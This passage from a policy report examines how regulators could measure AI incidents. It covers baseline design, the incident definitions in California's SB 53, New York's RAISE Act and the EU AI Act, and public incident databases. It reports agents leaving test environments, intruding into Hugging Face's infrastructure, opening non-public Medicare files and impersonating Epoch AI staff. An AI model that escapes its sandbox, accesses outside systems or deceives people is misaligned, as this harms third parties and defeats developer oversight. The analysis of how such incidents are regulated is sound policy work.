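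Voluntary measures can also fade. Brookings notes that SB 53 codifies much of what the big companies already claimed to do, which suggests that the law's effect in the first year may be small. Without the law, though, a company under pressure from a rival might have dropped some of those practices by the third year. A baseline that holds voluntary effort constant would miss the law's benefit in keeping those practices in place.

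A developer that installs new monitoring in December 2026 might be reacting to the escapes or to the stricter rules that Newsom proposed in November. If the proposal prompted the change, analysts who classify it as "voluntary" will underestimate the rule's effect. Board minutes or budget approvals from before the proposal could help separate the two motives, if companies were willing to share them.

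### One result and three conclusions

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In the year before a rule takes effect, developers run 100,000 agent tests and record 10 incidents, or one per 10,000 tests. In the rule's first year, they run 300,000 tests and record 12 incidents. At the old rate, they would have recorded 30. But they had already decided to monitor their agents more closely, which would have cut that number to 15 even without the rule.

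| Comparison | Incidents expected | Incidents recorded | Apparent effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's count | 10 | 12 | 20% more incidents |
| Forecast with three times the exposure | 30 | 12 | 60% fewer incidents |
| Forecast with three times the exposure and voluntary monitoring | 15 | 12 | 20% fewer incidents |

An opponent of the rule could cite the first row and a supporter the second, and both would have their arithmetic right. The third row is the correct comparison, because 15 is what would have happened without the rule. (With numbers this small, a gap of three incidents could also be chance.)

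The forecast of 15 incidents depends on disputable assumptions. Suppose developers would have adopted only half of the monitoring without the rule, and adopted the rest because they saw the rule coming. If each half covers the same number of tests, the forecast becomes 7.5 incidents from the half that would have been monitored anyway and 15 from the other, or 22.5 in all. Twelve incidents would then be about 47% below the forecast.

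Monitoring also finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed. If all of the monitoring was voluntary, as in the earlier case, and it raised the detection probability from 50% to 80%, developers would have recorded 24 incidents without the rule (15 × 80/50), and 12 would be a fall of half. Choosing between these answers requires more than the count of 12. It requires a record of what developers were doing before the rule and when they decided to do it.

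### What to settle before counting

Much of the dispute over such numbers comes from choices that analysts make after they have seen the results. To prevent this, a regulator would publish at least six decisions before the rule takes effect:

- The event definition. If an agent enters two systems at one company, officials should already have decided whether that is one incident or two.
- The unit of exposure. If developers double the number of test runs and each run lasts three times as long, runs have doubled but agent-hours have risen sixfold.
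- The period. This includes whether an incident belongs to the month in which it happened or the month in which somebody found it, since the two can be far apart.
- The detection method. Officials need to know who searches which logs, how often and with what tools.
- The data owner. OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by its base models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Outsiders could not calculate that for an unreleased model without OpenAI's help.
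- The revision rule. Definitions will need to change, so officials should say in advance when they will change them and how they will connect the old figures to the new.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare results over time, although it knows this understates what newer models can do. It also plans to change the starting position in the next version of its Zero Energy test. If it runs both versions on the same models, readers can tell how much of any change in scores comes from the change in the test. A regulator that changed its definition of an incident could likewise publish one year's figures under both definitions.

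The choice of what to measure is just as important. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes between a regulator's activities, the behaviour of the companies it regulates, and outcomes. For escapes, a regulator could measure its activities by the number of inspections its officials carry out, companies' behaviour by the share of test environments an independent party has checked, and outcomes by the number of outside systems agents entered. Coglianese prefers to measure the problem the rule is supposed to solve.

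Officials often have to settle for a proxy, an easier measure that should move with the outcome. But a proxy can stop serving its purpose when technology changes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and put royalties on digital recording equipment, but its definition of a digital recording left out files on computer hard drives. When the MP3 player arrived, a court found that the law did not cover it because it copied music from computers.

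People can also exploit a proxy. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union took advantage of the wording with missiles that would come down before completing an orbit. A developer judged on escapes per thousand test runs could lower its figure by splitting each long run into ten short ones. The figure could also rise without any manipulation if a typical run grew from an hour to a week, giving the agent far more chances to escape.

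According to the article, regulators can still use proxies. A 55 mph limit, for example, is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive dangerously at 50. The article's advice includes stating a rule's purpose in its text and reviewing the rule often, and both practices would also suit a metric.

### Telling the rule's effect from the trend

Even a good forecast can be wrong, and nobody can later observe what would have happened that year without the rule. Regulators of slower-moving industries have this problem too. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2017) made 34 comparisons of earlier and later estimates for a range of environmental rules, and found that the earlier ones tended to be slightly too high for both costs and benefits. Coglianese says in *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World*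 (The Regulatory Review, 2014) that careful research is needed to pinpoint the effects of particular regulatory procedures. The same caution applies to the effects of rules.

One method is to compare covered developers with similar developers whom the rule does not cover. Suppose, again with invented figures, that escapes per 100,000 runs rise from 4 to 5 among covered developers and from 4 to 8 among the others. A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the rule increased escapes by 25%. But if escapes among covered developers would also have risen to 8 without the rule, the rule cut them by 3 per 100,000 runs, or about 38%.

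A suitable comparison group is hard to find. The American laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the developers exempt from those duties are smaller and mostly run less capable models. Analysts could instead compare models just above and just below the 10^26 threshold, but CSIS could name only three above it, and the EU's heaviest duties apply to models on both sides of it.

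Staggered start dates provide a comparison without permanently exempting any developer. Half of the developers might have to verify their test environments from January and the other half from July. From January to June, the later group would show the trend without the rule. If escapes in that group also fell after July, there would be stronger evidence that the rule caused the fall.

With only a handful of developers, though, one bad week at one company could decide the result. The groups would also affect each other, since developers copy each other's safety measures and the July group would start preparing early. The January group would have a commercial grievance, because its rivals could skip the extra work for six months.

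Staggering the rule within each company would probably be better. A large developer may have hundreds of test environments, and there may be too few qualified people to verify them all at once. Officials could sort the environments by type of test, then choose by lottery which ones in each type go first. The lottery would prevent developers from skewing the comparison by putting the most dangerous environments first. If environments would have had to wait for verification anyway, the lottery need not delay protection overall, although officials might reasonably exempt from it a few environments too dangerous to wait.

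This design also has weaknesses. The same security staff look after all of a company's environments, so they will apply lessons from the first ones to those not yet under the rule, which will make the rule's effect look smaller than it is. A flaw in one widely used model could also cause escapes across many environments at once, so a hundred environments provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones would.

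The Hamilton Project's *Improving Regulatory Performance* suggests that agencies publicly announce a deadline for reviewing each rule. For a rule on test environments, officials would also need to order developers to keep separate records for each environment, starting some months before the first verification, because a developer that kept only a company-wide total could not recover the breakdown later.

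## What counts as an AI incident under the law

Officials who want a baseline count of AI incidents are mostly limited to the events that developers must report by law. The American frontier AI laws require a report mainly when someone is hurt or the damage is enormous, so they probably don't cover most of the escapes of 2026. The European definition is broader in some respects, but a developer can still read it as excluding an escape that hurts nobody.

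### The American definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
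- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

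These thresholds produce some odd results. A developer would have to report an escaped agent that injured one person. But if the agent destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer as the fourth item describes.

Only the fourth item requires no harm, so a near miss could be reportable only under that item. It is easy to overlook, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* omits it, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. The item is also hard to apply. The developer has to judge whether its model was deceptive and whether the deception showed that a catastrophe had become more likely, and two honest companies could disagree about the same log.

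A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

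New York's RAISE Act borrows California's definitions of both terms, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The reporting period also starts earlier. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), it begins when a company either determines that an incident happened or knows facts that reasonably suggest one did. A Californian developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating, but that argument would be much weaker in New York.

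California's and New York's reporting deadlines both depend on when the company discovers the incident, which can be long after it happens. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website. According to AI Central's opinion-blog post *Profitable Panic*, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, more than two months after the event. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, a report nine days after discovery would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

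New York's definition used to be broader. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, a safety incident included a frontier model acting by itself without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The March 2026 amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Developers now have one definition to follow instead of two, but New York's earlier definition could have covered many of that summer's escapes.

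Illinois's SB 315 closely mirrors California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Dunne (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing scope, definitions and core obligations. An event that is not reportable in California is therefore probably not reportable in the other two states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But developers have to disclose incidents only to the state. New York, like California, exempts incident reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out.

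### The European definition

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no numerical minimum, such as 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Some harm must have occurred, so near misses do not count.

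Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, turns this phrase into deadlines. They run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure
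- five days if it seriously breaches cybersecurity, for example through a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days if it kills someone
- fifteen days if it does other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

The five-day category is the most relevant to escaped agents, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not mention cyberattacks, and the Act's wording does not settle whether a break-in with no further harm is a serious incident. A developer could argue that it is not, and that the five-day deadline therefore never starts. The AI Office could reply that breaking into a company's servers is itself serious harm to property.

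A separate duty in Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date probably did not move. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will have little practical effect before then. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 55, the provision that matters for frontier developers.

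| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the Code) |
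| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public access | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive information |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI models left a cybersecurity test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests.

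Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI, the developer, disclosed its part five days later, on 21 July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026).

California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Act's text shows why. Nobody died or was injured, so the first and third items do not apply. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

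The deception item is more debatable. The test was designed to measure how well agents could find and exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion for evaluations might not apply. But the item covers only deceptive techniques used against the developer, and escaping a test environment is not necessarily deceptive. The agents' behaviour must also have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. One could argue that it did, because they attacked a real company without being told to, or that it did not, because they apparently sought only material related to their test.

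The duty to report also depends on which models were involved. SB 53 covers both internal and released models, but only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI said that several models took part, mainly an internal research model. If none of them had crossed that threshold, SB 53 would not have required a report, no matter what the agents did.

In Europe, the intrusion fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fairly well, apart from the doubt about Article 3(49) described above. But the Act's duties apply to models that a developer has put on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that they don't cover an unreleased research model. Diario TI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which would weaken that argument if the model was already on sale in the EU. The Commission's power to fine developers was not due to start until about three weeks after the intrusion.

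### The Medicare portal and two near misses

According to AI Central, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had opened non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics website. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint against OpenAI also mentions foreign government databases with sensitive health information. It is unclear whether the Medicare files contained data on individual patients, since a statistics portal may hold only totals.

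Eighty-four days is far longer than any of the deadlines above, but they would apply only if the event were reportable, and it probably wasn't. No injury is known. Even for a reportable incident, SB 53 requires the developer to tell the state but not the organisation whose system the agent entered. Australia would have had to rely on other laws or OpenAI's goodwill.

The complaint also alleges that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent left its environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the allegations are accurate, this was a near miss, and the delay points to a problem with how runs are stopped.

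A different kind of near miss happened in October, when the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to get into hidden parts of it, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that nobody was harmed and that no law required either organisation to publish its account.

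The Epoch case shows a gap in who has to report. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report, and Trajectory is not one. The developer whose models Trajectory was testing might have had to report the event if it had been serious enough, but might not have known about it. The agents deceived Epoch, but SB 53 counts only deception of the developer.

| Event | Reportable under the three state laws? | "Serious incident" under Article 3(49)? | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code? |
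|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, according to California | Arguable, as harm to property | Probably |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Doubtful without more evidence of harm | Possibly, depending on the files |
| Training run, 20 September 2026 | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI | No | Doubtful |
| Epoch AI website, October 2026 | No | No | Doubtful, since no harm is known |

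(The state laws' column applies their shared definition to all four events, although only California's law was in force at the time.)

### Eighty incidents or twenty-seven

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that "it lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", as quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, according to the complaint as reported by IBTimes UK. No court has tested these allegations.

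The claims in the suit are public nuisance and unfair competition, which fits the state's view that the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable under SB 53. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while a single failure to report under SB 53 can cost up to $1 million.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour since the intrusion, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports him as saying that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its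 safeguards. In his published statements, he neither confirmed nor disputed the figure of 80.

The state has described the 80 incidents in different ways. The complaint calls them losses of control. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face intrusion "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", and Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents". These phrases could refer to quite different things, because an agent that opens a web page it should not have is out of control but has not attacked anyone. IBTimes UK warns that the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

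Both numbers could be accurate if OpenAI and the state were counting differently, and there are several ways that could have happened.

One possible explanation for the different counts is that OpenAI gave the state a list of test runs and the public a list of events, some of which covered several runs. For example, if 20 of the 27 public incidents involved one run each and the other seven involved nine runs each, the 27 incidents would include 83 losses of control (20 + 63), and OpenAI would have hidden nothing.

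Whether an event counts as an incident may also depend on whose systems the agents entered. The complaint includes cases in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. A company might report these to investigators but leave them off a public list of incidents that affected other people. It might also leave out cases where an agent reached the internet but did nothing harmful there.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI, which has been disclosing incidents gradually since the summer, waits to disclose each one until it has investigated and told the affected organisation. If so, the public count would rise from 27 towards 80 over the following months. If it stayed at 27, this explanation would be much weaker.

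The remaining possibility, which California alleges, is that OpenAI knew of many more incidents than it was willing to make public. Differences in definition do not rule this out. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and did not answer its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

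A short table could settle most of the dispute. For each of the 80, OpenAI would list the date, the test run, the system the agent reached, whether that system belonged to someone else, when OpenAI found out, and which public disclosure, if any, covers it. A court may eventually order something like this. Until then, neither number is a usable baseline. An official who took 27 as last year's figure and then received 80 reports under a new law might conclude that incidents had tripled, when companies had only changed how they counted them.

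### High and low thresholds

A high threshold gives officials very little data. If only deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses count, a state might receive no reports for years, and officials could not tell whether the rules were working or developers had been lucky. Reports would arrive only after the harm the law was supposed to prevent.

A low threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose a law required developers to report every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment. One developer's software logs every blocked connection, so the developer files 4,000 reports. Another's logs only successful connections, so that developer files six. Newspapers would probably report that the first developer had nearly 700 times as many incidents, even though the second may well be more dangerous.

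In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a narrow reporting duty that concentrates on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. He argued that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and collect unnecessary information, and that disclosure mandates sometimes backfire and produce little useful information. He also worried that reports could lead to lawsuits.

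Thierer said this in December 2025, before the escapes, and the worry about lawsuits looks better founded now. According to NPR, California's complaint against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures, which gives developers a reason to publish less. But California is also suing because it thinks OpenAI disclosed too little. Developers' lawyers might conclude that it is safest to disclose only what the law clearly requires, which would make the legal definition of an incident even more important.

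Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, argued in the same article that companies should have to report deaths, disruptions of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and should be able to report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. She said companies could find root causes by comparing several incidents. She also thought reporting would reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit, because a company that had learned from reported incidents could show that it had acted reasonably.

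The Epoch case supports Neely's point about causes. Trajectory reported a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, a detail that helps other evaluators avoid the same mistake and that a count of incidents would have left out. But voluntary reports are a poor basis for a baseline, since their number also depends on how willing companies are to report. Neely concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

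Lawmakers could encourage such reports by borrowing from aviation. In the United States, pilots send accounts of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. A similar rule for AI might protect developers from fines for near misses they report promptly. Lawmakers would need to decide whether to extend that protection to cases like Hugging Face's, where an outsider suffered a real intrusion, and many victims would reasonably object if they did.

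A middle option is to require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone can prove harm. OpenAI made a similar proposal in August, when it asked California to require monitoring for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's request was for monitoring, not reporting, but the same wording would work for a reporting rule. Newsom has separately asked state agencies how to extend reporting to more loss-of-control incidents.

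An investigator can usually check unauthorised entry against the logs of both organisations, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion. The Hugging Face intrusion would count, and the Medicare case would too if the agent had no permission to open the files. The Epoch case would count only if the agents got into something the public could not reach. Going by OpenAI's figures, a large developer might file a few dozen reports a year, enough to reveal patterns and few enough for officials to read. This definition would still miss escapes that nobody noticed and cases in which an agent stayed inside the developer's own network.

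### California's first summary

There appears to be no public confirmation that any developer has filed a critical safety incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services or a serious incident report with the EU AI Office. Some may have been filed without public knowledge, because both kinds of report are largely confidential. But California decided that the best-known incident of the year did not qualify, so the state may well have received none.

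Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar yearly report about warnings from developers' employees, which could reveal problems that the companies did not report.

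The Act requires little else. The reporting section, as published by Counsel Stack, does not require the office to say how many reports it rejected as below the threshold, how many came from the public, or how much testing developers did. Anonymity will also be difficult because there are so few developers. If the summary described one cyberattack by escaped agents in July, readers would know which company was involved, so officials might have to describe the attack too vaguely to be useful.

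The incident form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Act does not require the form to ask when the developer discovered the incident. Without the discovery date, officials could not calculate how long incidents go unnoticed, or check from the form alone whether the developer met the 15-day deadline. The office could presumably add the question, and this would be one of the easiest improvements to make.

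If the first summary reports no incidents, that could mean that frontier AI caused no serious harm in California's first year of reporting, that developers failed to detect or report some harm, or that the definition excluded what happened. After the escapes of 2026, the definition is clearly at least part of the explanation. Ziosi's list of California's remaining tasks includes getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

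The office and the attorney general may also share individual reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. A legislator drafting a bill in December 2026 could therefore ask to see any reports that exist as well as the summary, though the office could refuse.

A federal law could later interrupt the state's records. Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would make incident reporting mandatory, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*. If one passes with a standard at least as strict as California's, the state's office may let developers comply with the federal standard instead, even if it doesn't require reports to California. Unless the federal agency shared its reports, the state's yearly count could then fall to zero even if incidents were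 increasing.

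## What public incident databases record and miss

California's first summary may contain no incidents, but public databases contain thousands. Volunteers, researchers and an intergovernmental organisation compile these databases mostly from the news, using much looser definitions than the statutes do. The totals an official might use as a baseline depend heavily on what journalists cover and how the compilers work.

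### From a news story to an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is modelled on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a published report, such as a news article or a legal complaint, and an editor decides whether to accept it. The editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The database can therefore include unproven allegations.

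The editors group all reports of the same event under one number, so the Hugging Face intrusion is a single entry, Incident 1604, although hundreds of agents took part. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, researchers had coded harms in detail for 214 of more than 750 incidents, using a taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Software does nearly all of this work at the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify each article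 separately, and the majority classification becomes the event's label.

Another model uses three of the articles to write a summary and rate the severity. To find duplicates, the software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model judges whether any describes the same event. The published steps do not include a person checking each entry, and the OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

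MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AIID by cause, type of risk and severity. It had covered 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. It rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) across ten types of harm. The tracker adds detail about the AIID's incidents but collects none of its own, so it cannot show whether the AIID's count is correct.

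The severity scores are also shaky. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot check in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models matched the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but that is a low standard. If a regulator counted only "severe" incidents, the count could change a lot depending on who rated them.

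### Why the totals differ tenfold

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, with a six-month average of 326 a month, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. That monthly average is close to the AIID's total for all of 2025.

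Both databases have kept growing. The AI Incident Database's editors added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, and by mid-November its newest entry was number 1828. The OECD's total was more than 17,000 in September.

The gap exists partly because software can read 1,000 events a day, while the AIID relies on a small group of editors. The OECD also includes hazards, such as a September 2026 entry on a speech in which China's minister of state security warned of AI-driven threats. But hazards probably explain only a little of the difference. In 2024, about a quarter of the entries in the OECD's database were marked as future threats. If that share still held, removing them would leave nearly 13,000 entries.

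Duplicates may inflate the OECD's figure too. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could produce several entries, whereas the AIID's editors would normally attach all the articles to one incident. The OECD's description also gives two inconsistent rates for new entries, about 10 and about 30 a day, and only the lower one fits an average of 326 a month.

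Someone with a policy question about workplace harms can get very different counts from the two databases. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched both in August 2024. The OECD's monitor listed 600 incidents since January 2023 that affected workers in the United States. In the AIID, Ledford searched for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results, and kept 57 incidents from all countries and years.

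The two searches counted different things. Ledford left speculative harms out of the AIID set, but 35% of the OECD's 600 entries were future threats. Excluding those leaves about 390, still nearly seven times the AIID count. The OECD's "workers" label also covers people who build AI systems, so some of its entries may have little to do with AI replacing or managing staff. An official who wanted to know how often AI harms workers could get either count, but neither database was designed to measure that.

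### What counts as one incident

Even careful editors cannot always tell where one incident stops and another starts. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some children went into foster care. The AIID's editors treat the scandal as one incident, but they could reasonably have counted each family's case separately.

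A chatbot with millions of users might give thousands of them the same false answer. The AIID's editors have proposed calling such cases "variants" of a known incident. This keeps the list manageable, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of how many people were harmed. One flaw in a widely used frontier model could cause failures at a hundred companies and still appear as one entry.

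Other harms are too spread out to have an identifiable victim. The AIID has an entry on research suggesting that YouTube recommended content about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on an election could be serious.

A system's logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and it may be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues point out that mandatory reporting would not fully solve this problem, because developers do not always know the facts either.

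### How the news distorts the count

Journalists favour surprising or controversial events. Ledford found that worker-related entries in the OECD's monitor were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and noted that the Hollywood strikes had received heavy coverage regardless of how exposed the industry was to AI. A regulator who relied on those entries might worry more about actors than about warehouse staff.

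OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the increase in incidents as exponential, but the OECD also notes on the monitor's main page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true because the amount of AI news is growing as well. If incident stories double while AI coverage triples, the incident share falls by a third. Neither figure shows whether a given AI system has become more or less likely to fail.

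*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 AIID incidents and found that the reports behind them were almost exclusively in English. A few people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent in only one. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

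The editors have tried to correct this, but their efforts create new distortions. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often incidents occur. But the extra searching has preserved cases that foreign media had mostly ignored.

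The most important bias for frontier AI is that outsiders can't see what happens inside a developer's test environments. Atherton placed 11 of the 148 entries in a category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, only two of the 11 concern a frontier developer's own evaluations: the Hugging Face intrusion, and a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posted material on public websites. California's complaint alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. The two counts may cover different periods and use different definitions, but a journalist wouldn't have known about most of the alleged events unless OpenAI disclosed them.

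Companies rarely supply missing details afterwards. In 2023, the AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports with that tag and judged that only five were direct, official responses from a responsible company. Most of the others were reactions from victims, legislators and others, or comments given at the request of a journalist or regulator.

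Because some incidents are discovered late, the most recent counts are the least complete. By the dates in Atherton's list, fewer than 60 of the 148 incidents added from May to July had happened in those three months. One, a wrongful arrest in Maryland, dated from 2021, and about 40 dated from 2025. Stanford's figure of 362 for 2025 probably doesn't include those 40, so the total for that year may already be around 400. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) carries a warning that counts for past years keep changing. A fair comparison of two years needs counts taken the same number of months after each year ended.

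Finally, the compilers change their methods. The OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier entries to match. Until that work is finished, a chart spanning that date will partly reflect the change of software. Totals can also fall. The OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when its newest entry was dated 16 September. Reclassification or merging might explain the drop.

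### Why companies keep quiet

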